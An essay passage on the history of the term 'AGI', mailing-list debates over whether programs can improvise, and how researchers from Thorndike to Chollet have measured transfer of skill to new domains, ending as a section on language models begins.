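In about 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the phrase in a 1997 article, but Goertzel learned of this only years later. *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002), a list of questions for comparing designs, already used the abbreviation in May of that year. Wang dates AGI as a research field to Goertzel and Pennachin's book.

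The inventor Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for nearly the same thing, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel used "narrow AI" too, but he disliked "strong AI" because its natural opposite is "weak", which seemed an unfair label for a chess computer like Deep Blue, and because Searle had already given the term another meaning. Some researchers resented the division. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls it a pejorative because it implied that everyone else was wasting their effort on limited aims.

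In autumn 2002, Goertzel told a sceptic on the list that an AGI should solve new types of problem without anyone formulating those problems for it or modifying it to suit them. The General Problem Solver does not meet this definition, because a person had to formulate each kind of problem it handled. Goertzel treated generality as a matter of degree. He thought people had much more of it than Deep Blue, and that other possible minds might have much more than people.

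The sceptic believed that the real aim was consciousness, and that nobody could build it out of Turing machine programs. Goertzel replied that he had once believed this too, but no longer found any argument for it convincing, including Penrose's. He still suspected that consciousness was connected with chance, which seems to rule out a deterministic program. But he had come to think that chance is relative to an observer. He could not predict in detail what his own system, Novamente, would do, so to him its behaviour involved chance. He offered this argument, which concerns consciousness rather than generality, as speculation and didn't expect it to persuade anyone.

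In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel said he made no big effort to build a community around the term "AGI" until 2005. The mailing list's most persistent critic was active there by early 2008.

### Routine and improvisation

Mike Tintner said he knew very little about software and came to the subject from psychology and philosophy. He believed machines could be generally intelligent, but he objected to programs, by which he meant instructions fixed in advance, like the itinerary for a journey.

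In January 2008 Tintner contrasted this with how a hungry person finds food. They go to the fridge, and they think about where else to look only if the right food isn't there. They might then ask someone, cook a dish they don't normally make, or go to a restaurant. Tintner thought the person started with a goal and a rough sketch and filled in the rest as they went, and he found it absurd to suppose that they had a plan for this journey from the start.

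In another message from about that time, he argued that a general intelligence must be able to cross into any domain, including art, politics and business. He complained that the list's members worked mainly on the logical, mathematical and verbal problems they were comfortable with. The complaint was reasonable, since they called their field artificial general intelligence.

He gave his best example later, probably in 2012. A robot in an orderly warehouse can fetch a box of diamonds because it knows that the box is in row G and which aisles lead there. After an earthquake has thrown everything about, the box could be anywhere and may be crushed out of shape. The robot has to pick a likely place, take a step or two towards it, and see what it finds. If something is in the way, it may have to move the obstacle, perhaps with a grip it has never used, or try another direction. Nobody could list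 its options beforehand, because many become apparent only once it is in the wreckage.

Tintner distinguished narrow AI, which carries out a routine, from general intelligence, which improvises a new course of action. He also thought improvisation explained generality, because a system that can improvise a solution to one kind of problem should be able to do so for any kind.

Tintner's case resembles Dreyfus's argument that nobody can write down in advance everything that might matter. But Dreyfus drew mainly on the experience of being a skilled person with a body, whereas Tintner saw no mechanical or computational mystery in improvisation and thought engineers should simply start building robots that improvised.

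### The piano and the punch card

In May 2013 Tintner asked the list to think of a piano as a universal machine, since its keys could in principle control any mechanical action. He compared an algorithm to a punched card that plays the piano. The card plays one particular key at each point, so it plays one particular tune and can't use the other keys, though they are available at every moment. A complicated set of cards can play several tunes, but the set of tunes is still fixed.

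Tintner wanted a machine that could try different keys to hear how they sound, as an improvising musician does. He called it the Tintner Machine. It would still run a program, but a nondeterministic one that let it try any of several keys at each point. The choice did not have to be random. If the goal was sad music, for example, the machine might mostly try low keys. He invited someone to work out a formal version as a counterpart to Turing's machine.

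A program can contain conditional rules, such as Minsky's rule about the door, which make its next action depend on what it has just observed. Comparing a program to the piano is therefore misleading, because a piano controlled by a punched card plays the same notes whatever is happening in the room.

### Replies from the list

Richard Loosemore had made a broader version of this point in January 2008, using the example of a series of children learning calculus. One child receives explicit steps for a single problem and follows them blindly. Another learns general rules and has to decide which apply. A third also memorises the background to the rules. A fourth learns enough mathematics to see how the parts connect. The last learns only how to learn, gets a mathematics book, and eventually does original research. Nobody would describe this last child as just following the teacher's instructions,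 even though the teacher supplied the method of learning. Loosemore thought Tintner was treating all programs like the first child's instructions.

This is a good answer to the claim that programs must be itineraries, but it is very weak evidence that a program like the last child exists. Loosemore said that his own design and Goertzel's were at least that complex, but neither could take a textbook and become a mathematician.

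Goertzel asked whether a computer simulation of a human brain would be uncreative just because it ran on program code. This is close to Deutsch's argument, and to answer it Tintner needed to say what such a simulation would leave out. Goertzel also called non-algorithmic programming a contradiction in terms. He was right in the ordinary sense of the words, because a computer program is a set of exact instructions.

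He also cited software he had written in 1994 that improvised music using fractals and genetic programming, a method that repeatedly mutates and recombines programs and keeps those that score best. Tintner replied that such software only combines ready-made chords and phrases in predetermined ways, while a true improviser would come up with new ones and might try to invent an instrument.

By this stage the argument had moved from new courses of action to new elements. Goertzel's *Can Computers Be Creative?* (2012) is an imaginary dialogue about this, prompted partly by Tintner's role on the list. The sceptic holds that computers can only rearrange what people put into them, while a human mind can produce something radically new. The other speaker answers that novelty depends on how the observer describes things. Someone watching a pan of water has to add a word for bubbles when it boils,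 but an observer who tracked every particle and knew the laws of physics would have predicted the boiling and needed no new words. Likewise, a musical phrase may be new to a listener even though it is a rearrangement of notes, whether a person or a program produced it.

The point about observers is persuasive, but some of the dialogue's other arguments are weaker. Goertzel's speaker says that all scientific data amount to a finite set of numbers, so a computational model can always fit them. That is true, but a table listing the numbers would also fit them and would predict nothing. The same speaker concedes to the sceptic that computers need much more specialised preparation for each task than people do. That difference was real and important, even if radical novelty is an illusion.

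Jim Bromer objected to classifying whole programs as narrow or general. In a message from about 2013, he proposed classifying their parts instead, so that a general part could call narrow ones. A part would be general if it used many kinds of learned knowledge to reach a judgement and the result could guide further learning. This would explain how a general system could contain any number of fixed routines, which Tintner admitted human activities also contain. Bromer had only a preliminary definition of judgement, however, so he had said where in a program the generality should be but not how to write it.

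At the end of August 2012, Steve Richfield argued to Tintner that if people can state something, they can put it into mathematical notation and program it, but if they can't state it, they can't program it. Tintner answered that nobody can state any concept mathematically, since the square of geometry covers far less than what people mean by "square". Rose, another list member, read Tintner more charitably, as pointing to powerful mental processes that people carry out without knowing how.

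If such processes exist, the second half of Richfield's dilemma is wrong. The weights in Samuel's checkers program are another counterexample. A programmer only needs to be able to state how to look for something and how to recognise it.

### Trying every branch

Computer scientists had been using a formal version of the Tintner Machine, the nondeterministic Turing machine, for decades. An ordinary Turing machine has at most one instruction for each combination of state and symbol, but a nondeterministic one may have several, and it counts as solving a problem if at least one series of choices leads to a solution. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott introduced the idea in 1959 for a simpler type of machine. In 1967 Robert Floyd described programs with a command to choose any of several values, which is very nearly what Tintner was asking for, and gave a mechanical method for turning them into ordinary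 programs.

An ordinary machine can imitate a nondeterministic one by trying every branch. Suppose each step offers at most three choices. The ordinary machine numbers them 1, 2 and 3, and lists every series of choices, shortest first: 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 21 and so on. It runs the program from the beginning with each series in turn. If some series of ten choices leads to a solution, the machine will find a solution within 88,572 runs, the number of series with ten choices or fewer.

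This can be extremely slow, but a nondeterministic machine still cannot solve any problem that an ordinary one can't. Adding random choices doesn't help either, because a machine can try all their possible results in the same way. Changing the programming language also doesn't help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine* that the Church–Turing thesis implies that any reasonable language is equivalent in power to Turing machines.

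So a few lines of ordinary code can make a piano play any key at any point. An 88-key piano has about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences of ten notes, and a short program can go through them all. Very few are worth hearing, so the program needs some way to favour those. Tintner's advice about low keys and sad music is an ordinary heuristic, which a programmer has to write or a program has to learn.

### A robot in a wrecked warehouse

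A simplified version of the earthquake example shows how an ordinary program can improvise a route. Let the warehouse be a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each clear or blocked by rubble. The robot starts on a clear square. It can sense which neighbouring squares are clear, and whether the box is in its own square. It moves one square at a time and remembers where it has been. The program has four instructions:

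1. Mark this square as visited. If the box is here, stop.
2. Look north, east, south and west, in that order. Move to the first square that is clear and unvisited, and go back to instruction 1.
3. If there is no such square, step back to the square from which you first entered this one, and go back to instruction 2.
4. If there is no such square and you are at the start, report that the box cannot be reached.

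Suppose the robot starts in the south-west corner, at column 1, row 1, and the box is at column 3, row 2. Rubble blocks (1, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 3). The robot goes north to (1, 2), finds no way on, and steps back. It then goes east to (2, 1) and (3, 1), and north to the box. If the rubble at (2, 2) were at (2, 1) instead, the same program, which has neither route written in it, would take the robot north to (1, 2), then east through (2, 2) to the box.

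The program finds the box in every layout where the robot can reach it. Suppose the robot stopped without finding the box, although a clear path led there from the start. It visited the start but not the box, so somewhere on the path a visited square is next to an unvisited one. But the robot never backs out of a square, or stops at the start, while a clear neighbour is still unvisited, so it would have entered that neighbour. It can enter at most 99 new squares and back out of each once, so it finishes within 198 moves. The programmer did not have to think about any of the roughly 6 × 10²⁹ ways to arrange the rubble.

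The robot is following a routine for searching, as Tintner could reply, but it also makes up its route one step at a time, changes direction when it meets an obstacle, and discovers its options as it goes. That is most of what he meant by improvising, so routine and improvisation are not opposites. A fixed method can produce a new course of action, just as the fixed school rule for addition produces new answers.

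He also thought nobody was building exploring robots, and contrasted his ideal with NASA's remotely controlled rovers. But the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, could steer themselves around rocks for short stretches between instructions from Earth.

### What the programmer still supplies

The grid program leaves out the part of Tintner's example in which the robot shifts obstacles and tries new grips. If a light crate blocks the only way to the box, the program reports that the box cannot be reached. A person would move the crate. The program can't find this solution because its author described each square as either clear or blocked and gave the robot four moves, none of which pushes anything.

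The author can add pushing, but the problem becomes much harder. The program has to track the position of the rubble as well as the robot. The argument that the program always succeeds no longer works, because it depended on the robot being able to step back, and a push may trap the robot or bring down a shelf. More importantly, the author had to notice that pushing mattered.

A lower-level description leaves more for the program to discover. Suppose the author gives the robot control of a hand with ten joints, each with ten possible positions, instead of a list of grips. That allows ten billion postures, including useful grips that nobody has named. Goertzel's argument about observers would suggest that if the robot finds one, it is new to anyone who thinks in terms of grips, even though someone who thinks in terms of joints would see only another combination. The search is also far larger,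 since hardly any of the ten billion postures will hold a crate. The robot is still limited to the joints it was given, just as the Tintner Machine can play any key on its piano but cannot add one.

Aaron Hosford, a programmer on the list who also wrote songs, said that he began a song by fiddling on the guitar until something interesting came out, then kept what sounded good and dropped the rest. He thought a program could do this if it had what was missing, a measure of what sounds good, which evolution has given people. To work in many fields, it would also have to detect the space of possibilities in each, such as the notes of a guitar or the points on a canvas. Hosford believed programmers could achieve this too, but that it would probably be much harder.

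The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a related distinction in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). Artists often produce new work that their existing style already made possible. In the deepest cases, they change the style itself and have ideas they could not have had before. The grid program explores a space its author laid out. Tintner's demand for new elements is best understood as a demand for programs that change the space, which Eurisko had done only rarely.

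The grid program also undermines his claim that a system able to improvise in one field could improvise in any, because it improvises routes very well and can do nothing else. The same search would work on many other puzzles, but only after a person described their situations and moves, as people did for the General Problem Solver.

### One example

In October 2012 Tintner challenged the list to give one example of an algorithm that had produced a single new element. He said there were none, and predicted that algorithms would never hold a real conversation, which language models have since done. His challenge was almost impossible to meet as stated, because anyone can describe a melody as old notes or a story as old words, even if a person wrote it. He would have had to say in advance what counted as an old element.

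Others in the field looked for fairer tests. According to the Foresight Institute's *agi roadmap meeting*, participants tried to define tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded narrow AI could not. One proposed task came from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's remark that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The task resembles finding a box in a wrecked warehouse, and an observer can tell whether the robot has succeeded without deciding whether anything it did was new.

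The list's members had no robot that could do it. The closest thing some of them had was OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source project, which included an evolutionary search through possible programs. An admirer on another forum argued that this already made it an AGI, since it would eventually adapt to any goal. But a similar promise can be made about Levin's search, and "eventually" can mean longer than the age of the universe. Hosford answered Tintner more candidly, saying that nobody on the list was claiming to have produced an AGI. He said that engineering has stages and that he was still building the tools, but Tintner still wanted to see a program that worked.

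## What counts as transfer to a new domain, 1901 to 2019

An observer can easily tell whether a robot has made coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it is harder to say how different that kitchen must be from the ones used for practice before the robot has done something its makers didn't prepare it for. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in studying people long before anyone tried to build an AGI.

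### How far people's skills carry over

Around 1900 many teachers defended Latin on the grounds that it trained the mind in general. They believed that a pupil who had learned to pay attention to Latin endings would pay better attention to everything. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea with simple tasks. For example, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, or every capital A on a sheet of 500 letters.

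Practice helped much less with the other tasks. One person spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut their time from 617 seconds to 431 and their errors from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, the same person became only about 3 per cent faster and made 50 errors instead of 15. Accuracy improved most clearly on pairs of letters such as *s* and *p*, which shared a letter with the practised pair. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves another only through "identical elements", parts the two tasks share, such as looking for an *s* or moving the eyes along lines of a certain width.

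Thorndike and Woodworth also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who did no practice in between. These people got faster too, so repeating a test accounts for some of the improvement. The evidence is weak by modern standards because most of the experiments had a single subject and the pages varied in difficulty. Thorndike and Woodworth called the work rough and claimed to show only general tendencies.

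Psychologists went on disagreeing for a century about whether "far" transfer happens, partly because they never settled what "far" meant. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed measuring the distance between learning and use along six separate dimensions:

| Dimension | A near case | A far case |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Mice, then rats | Science, then art |
| Place | The same room at school | School, then the beach |
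| Time | The same session | Years later |
| Purpose | Both academic | Academic, then play |
| Company | Alone both times | Alone, then in a large group |
| Form | The same written format | A lecture, then wood carving |

They also asked whether a person has to remember only how to carry out a method or must also notice that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had tested this difference in the early 1980s by asking people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10 per cent of people found it unaided. Among those who first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, about 30 per cent found it. When the experimenters hinted that the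 story might help, about 75 per cent did. Most people could use the idea but didn't notice that it was relevant, so whoever gives the hint is doing part of the transfer for them.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether lessons in chess or music improve other abilities. In 2016 they found that children who had learned chess scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on school subjects and mental tests than children who had not. But few of the studies gave the other children a comparable new activity, so the excitement of doing something different might explain the gain. Their 2017 review of chess, music and memory training found that better-designed studies reported smaller effects. Their 2020 review covered 54 studies of music lessons, with nearly 7,000 children, and found a benefit close to zero in studies that assigned children at random and gave the comparison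 group another activity. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, 30 hours of chess had no effect on mathematics a year later.

These results fit what psychologists know about chess skill. Masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but they lose most of this advantage with random positions. Much of what they have learned is chess patterns, which don't help with algebra. Long and varied training may transfer more widely. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points.

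So it would be unfair to call a program narrow because mastering chess did not make it better at medicine, since this hardly happens in people either. A grandmaster who takes up plumbing starts as a beginner, but can learn the trade because they already understand spoken instructions, recognise a pipe, know that water runs downhill, and can see when a joint still leaks. Training studies don't measure this shared background because everyone in them has it. If people are the standard, a general system needs to be able to learn an unfamiliar field from a modest amount of instruction, without anybody redesigning it first.

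### DARPA's levels of transfer

In 2005 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a Transfer Learning programme with a list of ten levels of transfer. Gorski and Laird (2007) explain in *Investigating Transfer Learning in the Urban Combat Testbed* that each level describes a relationship between two tasks. The system learns on a source task and then tries a target task. Researchers compare its results on the target task with those of the same system without the source experience. Klenk, Aha and Molineaux (2011) write in *The Case for Case-Based Transfer Learning* that the benefit can be better initial performance on the target task, faster learning, or better final performance.

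In *Measuring the level of transfer learning by an AP Physics problem-solver*, Klenk and Forbus (2007) tested a system called a Companion on six of the levels. In one source problem, an astronaut on a planet without air throws a ball upwards at 4 metres per second. The ball rises 5 metres, and the task is to find the strength of gravity, *g*. At the top the ball's speed is zero, so 0 = 4² − 2 × *g* × 5, and *g* is 1.6 metres per second squared.

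The lowest level, parameterisation, changes only the numbers. With a throw of 6 metres per second and a height of 9 metres, the same steps give *g* = 2. In an example of the fifth level, restyling, an alien on an asteroid throws a rock. The sixth, composing, requires ideas from more than one earlier problem. For example, a cord might pull a box upwards and then snap, so the solver must combine the forces on the box with the equation for a thrown ball.

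The Companion started with some basic mathematics and everyday concepts, but no physics equations. After each quiz, it received worked solutions and stored them. For a new problem, it retrieved the most similar solution and matched its parts to those of the new problem, such as the alien with the astronaut and the rock with the ball. It then carried over steps, such as setting the speed at the top to zero, after checking that their conditions held in the new problem.

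The Educational Testing Service, which runs the real exam, tested the system. Studying 20 source problems gave it a head start of 88 per cent at three of the levels, but only 25 per cent at the level where it helped least. At one level the version without source experience sometimes did better, because a mistake in a worked solution had led it to a wrong value that happened to produce the right answer. The Qualitative Reasoning Group's *AP Physics Experiments* attributes such errors to the funder's deadlines. The researchers corrected the errors and ran a second experiment. Klenk and colleagues report that the system then had perfect scores on five levels and a head start of 75 per cent on composing.

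That is good evidence that the Companion could reuse what it had studied. The size of its head start is less impressive, because a Companion without worked solutions had no equations and could solve hardly any problems. All the problems were variations on four types, which cover roughly a fifth of the mechanics questions in the exam. People had also translated them into formal statements with a common vocabulary. Klenk and Forbus described all six levels as near transfer. They left analogies between fields, such as using knowledge of flowing water to understand heat, for later work.

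Gorski and Laird worked on the first eight levels in a modified shooting game, where an agent had to find and defuse a bomb. If the agent learned that it couldn't jump over an obstacle labelled as tall, it could assume the same about others with that label and waste less time in the target task. The researchers sensibly used the same agent at every level, but they had written more than 530 of its roughly 600 rules specifically for this work. The agent was therefore moving between tasks in a domain they had thoroughly prepared it for.

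Thomas Hinrichs and Forbus attempted more distant transfer in *Transfer Learning Through Analogy In Games* (2011). They began with similar situations in the strategy game Freeciv, then moved on to pairs of games whose descriptions used different terms. Their system had to work out which terms corresponded. A person does part of the same work when noticing that a general's problem resembles a doctor's. People still wrote the formal descriptions of the games.

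### Playing a game from its rules

Another approach was to keep the task secret from the developers. The General Game Playing competition, which Michael Genesereth and colleagues at Stanford University started in 2005, gives each program the rules of a game in a formal language. The program has a few minutes to prepare and then a limited time for each move. The games have included puzzles, variants of familiar board games, and newly invented games. Entrants can't adjust their programs once they know the game, so they can't build in an opening book or a list of useful features for it.

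CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It needed no advice about strategy because it could learn which moves were promising by simulating games to the end, often with random moves. To decide which move to simulate next, it picked the one with the highest value of:

average result + *C* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of simulations from the current position, *n* is the number that began with the move being scored, and *C* sets how much to favour moves that have been tried less. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and *C* is 1. After 100 simulations, one move has an average of 0.6 from 60 tries and another has 0.5 from 10 tries. Their values are about 0.88 and 1.18, so the program tries the second move again. This gives moves with unlucky early results another chance, while the program soon turns away from moves that keep doing badly.

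CadiaPlayer goes further than the General Problem Solver (GPS), which also used one method for many problems but was tested on descriptions written to suit it by the people testing it. CadiaPlayer had to work from whatever description the organisers supplied, and it played games its programmers had never seen. It is a counterexample to the claim that a program can play only the games its makers had in mind.

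Whether CadiaPlayer entered a new domain depends on how broadly a domain is defined. It could enter many domains if each game counts as one, but it stayed within a single domain if all games with complete formal rules count as one. Those rules define every legal move, its effect, and what counts as winning, so a program can simulate the game exactly. Someone repairing a leaking pump has no such description to work from. The General Game Playing competition also did not test whether experience with one game helped with the next.

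### One method, many games

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described in *Nature* a system that learned 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It received the pixels on the screen, the score, and a list of possible joystick actions, but not the rules. The researchers used the same learning method, network design and settings for every game.

The network estimated how many points each action would eventually lead to. It learned by comparing its estimate for an action with a better-informed one made a moment later:

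target = points just gained + 0.99 × best estimate for the next screen

If an action gained 1 point and the best estimate for the next screen was 5, the target was 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had estimated 4 for that action, training adjusted the network's weights to raise the estimate. Samuel's checkers program had corrected its scores in much the same way, but it chose from features Samuel had written, whereas the Atari network learned its own from the pixels.

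The system reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, and far exceeded the tester on some. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to carry out a long series of correct actions before scoring. It played each game for about 38 days of game time, while the tester had practised for about two hours.

That comparison is partly unfair to the program, because the tester already knew what ladders, keys and enemies were. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that such knowledge no longer helped, and the time people took to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of people's speed, but probably not all of the difference between the tester's two hours and the program's 38 days.

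The researchers used the same learning method for all 49 Atari games, but they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. No network used anything it had learned in one game to play another. Training the same network on a second game tended to destroy its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious showed that even a small change within one game could make performance collapse. They trained a later DeepMind method on *Breakout*, then moved the player's paddle slightly higher on the screen, a difference a person would barely notice.

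DeepMind's AlphaZero, which the company announced in December 2017 and described in *Science* a year later, combined a network with a search through possible moves. The network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and the search improved on its suggestions. AlphaZero then adjusted the network to match both the results of the search and the outcome of each game. It had the rules but no human games to copy, and it learned entirely by playing itself:

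| Game | Games of self-play | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days |

AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go. It won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish and lost 6. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The training was quick only because thousands of specialised chips played games in parallel. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

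These systems are strong evidence against Samuel's expectation that an efficient learning method would need reprogramming for every new use, because DeepMind could switch essentially the same program from chess to Go by changing the rules and the encoding of the board. They are not evidence of transfer as psychologists or DARPA measured it, because one system's training in chess did not help another learn Go. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), an announcement about a later programme on machines that keep learning, still described AI systems as unable to adapt to situations "outside their programming or training".

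### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that results of this kind measure the wrong thing, because developers can "buy" skill at any task they know in advance by building in the answers or supplying more practice.

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), François Chollet imagined a program that stores every situation in a game with a good response, then handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it could do almost nothing else, and more examples would not change that. A high score is good evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have learned it using abilities that also work on other tasks. It is weaker evidence in a machine, because the skill may come from the engineer's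 ability rather than the machine's.

Chollet objected that when developers have seen a type of puzzle, they can work out the method and write it into the program, and the test then measures the developers' skill. Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY, which solved geometrical puzzles from intelligence tests in the 1960s, illustrates this problem. Chollet therefore distinguished between situations that are new only to the system and situations that are new to both the system and its developer. Only the second kind tests what he called developer-aware generalisation.

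He arranged the ability to cope with new situations on a ladder:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalise to.
- **Local.** The system handles new cases of a familiar kind, after plenty of examples. A program trained on photographs of cats and dogs can label photographs it has not seen.
- **Broad.** The system handles a wide range of related tasks, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. A robot that made coffee in any kitchen would qualify.
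- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met.

On this account, the school rule for addition does not generalise at all, because its author could prove beforehand that it would work for every sum. Chollet classed the machine learning of 2019 as local generalisation. He thought that arguably no AI system had reached broad generalisation, and that only people, and possibly some other animals, showed extreme generalisation.

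### Skill per unit of knowledge and practice

Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system turns what it is given into new skill. In simplified form, the score for one task is:

skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks, weighted by how much one values each, and over the possible courses of training.

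Suppose two systems end up playing a new game equally well, one after ten million games and the other after twenty million, and their makers gave each of them prior knowledge worth another ten million games. If skill and difficulty are both 1 and games are counted in millions, the first system scores 1 ÷ (10 + 10) = 1/20 and the second scores 1 ÷ (10 + 20) = 1/30, so the first is one and a half times as efficient. But if the second had started with no prior knowledge, it would have scored 1 ÷ (0 + 20) = 1/20, the same as the first. We therefore can't tell which system is more intelligent from the number of games alone.

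Chollet counted information rather than games, measuring it by the length of the shortest program that does a job. If the shortest program that plays the new game well enough is 1,000 bits long, and someone who already had the untrained system would need only 700 more bits to write it, the system's prior knowledge is 300/1,000, or 0.3. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. If a fast learner takes in all it needs from the first ten lessons, later repetitions add nothing to its total, but they do count against a slow learner that still needs them.

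Chollet defines the difficulty of generalising as how far the simplest behaviour that worked in training falls short of what the test requires. In his example with points on a line, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The very short rule that positive numbers are true fits both. The test point is −0.1 and its label is true, so the short rule fails. A longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, since −0.1 is 0.25 from 0.15 and 0.65 from −0.75. If the test point had been labelled false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. This fits the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no way of going beyond the examples is best for every problem.

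This is why Chollet tied the measure to a range of tasks, and for general intelligence he chose the tasks that people can do. He compared the mind to the body, which can swim, dance and climb mountains although it evolved for none of them, but is useless on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

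A fair comparison between a person and a machine then needs the same tasks, the same target level of skill, and similar prior knowledge. Chollet proposed tests that assume only what infants seem to have, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. With the paper, he published ARC, a set of puzzles based on this principle.

### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate the full score because it requires the length of the shortest program for a task, which no program can find in general. This is also why no computer can run AIXI exactly. Chollet conceded that measuring everything a system knows beforehand would be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. The formula is therefore more a guide to designing tests than a way of scoring them.

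One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An experienced doctor who diagnoses a rare disease at once seems to be using intelligence, even if a student could learn more per hour. Chollet did not claim to have found the one true definition, so this is mainly a dispute over a word. But it matters in practice, because a system that already knew how to do every job would be extremely useful and would still score close to zero on Chollet's formula.

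The measure also ignores how much computing a system uses. If two systems learn equally well from three examples, they get the same score, even if one runs for a second and the other tests a trillion candidate programs. AIXI, which nobody can run, would presumably do very well. Chollet noted that the measure could also include computing, time, energy or risk, but thought that how efficiently a system uses information was the most useful thing to measure at the time.

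A high score on Chollet's measure of intelligence does not guarantee breadth, because the score is an average over whatever range of tasks somebody has chosen. A system could learn board games very efficiently and be unable to learn anything else. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) infers from Chollet's definition that a more intelligent system can apply its ability to a broader range of skills, and so is more generally intelligent, but the definition does not imply this.

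Yampolskiy (2021) raises a different objection to using human tasks as the range. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, he argues that people are not general intelligences, because other systems can learn things that people can't, such as estimating someone's age from an image of the retina. He would reserve "AGI" for a system that can learn anything learnable. Chollet agrees about the limits of people but thinks human tasks are the only range that anyone can yet test sensibly. Chollet's choice is better for the dispute over programs, since the sceptics claim only that a program can't do what people do when they enter a new field.

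A more serious gap in the measure concerns transfer. For simplicity, Chollet assumed that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge and keeps nothing from earlier tasks. If it did keep something useful, the formula would count that as prior knowledge and lower its score. A system that learned plumbing quickly because it had learned carpentry could therefore score lower than one that learned plumbing slowly from nothing. Chollet said the formula could be extended to cover learning over a lifetime. Until someone does that, DARPA's comparison between the same system with and without the earlier experience is a better test of transfer, while Chollet's account of how skill can come from built-in knowledge or extensive training shows what else testers have to control.

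### What good evidence would need

A convincing demonstration that a system has carried its ability into a new domain would meet these conditions:

1. **A stated distance.** Before the test, the researchers say how the new task differs from the old ones in its objects, rules, goals and form, so that nobody can redraw the boundary of the domain afterwards.
2. **A task unknown to the developers.** Other people choose it and keep it private until the system and its settings are final.
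3. **An inventory of prior knowledge.** This covers the training data, any built-in rules, and whatever the task description gives away, including the choice of which features to mention.
4. **No human help in between.** Nobody rewrites the program, translates the problem into a more convenient form, or hints that an earlier task is relevant.
5. **A comparison without the earlier experience.** The same system tries the new task with and without it. If possible, a third version gets an equal amount of unrelated training, like the children who take up another activity in a good study of chess lessons.
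6. **A record of practice and cost.** The researchers report how many attempts, examples and hours of computing the system needed on the new task, as well as its final score.
7. **Checks for right answers reached the wrong way.** Small changes that leave the problem essentially the same, such as moving a paddle, should make little difference.
8. **Several tasks and independent repetition.** One success may be luck, or may depend on a resemblance that nobody noticed.
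9. **A fair human standard.** If the researchers compare the system with people, both get the same instructions and similar practice, and the task does not depend on knowledge that only one side could have.

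## Language models and abilities nobody programmed, 2020 to 2026

Language models are hard to test for transfer. Their developers train them on a large share of everything people have put online, so nobody can fully list what a model has learned before it starts a new task. But these models are also the first programs that people can ask about almost anything, and by 2026 some were solving problems that no person had solved.

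### How people train a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. During training, another program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights.

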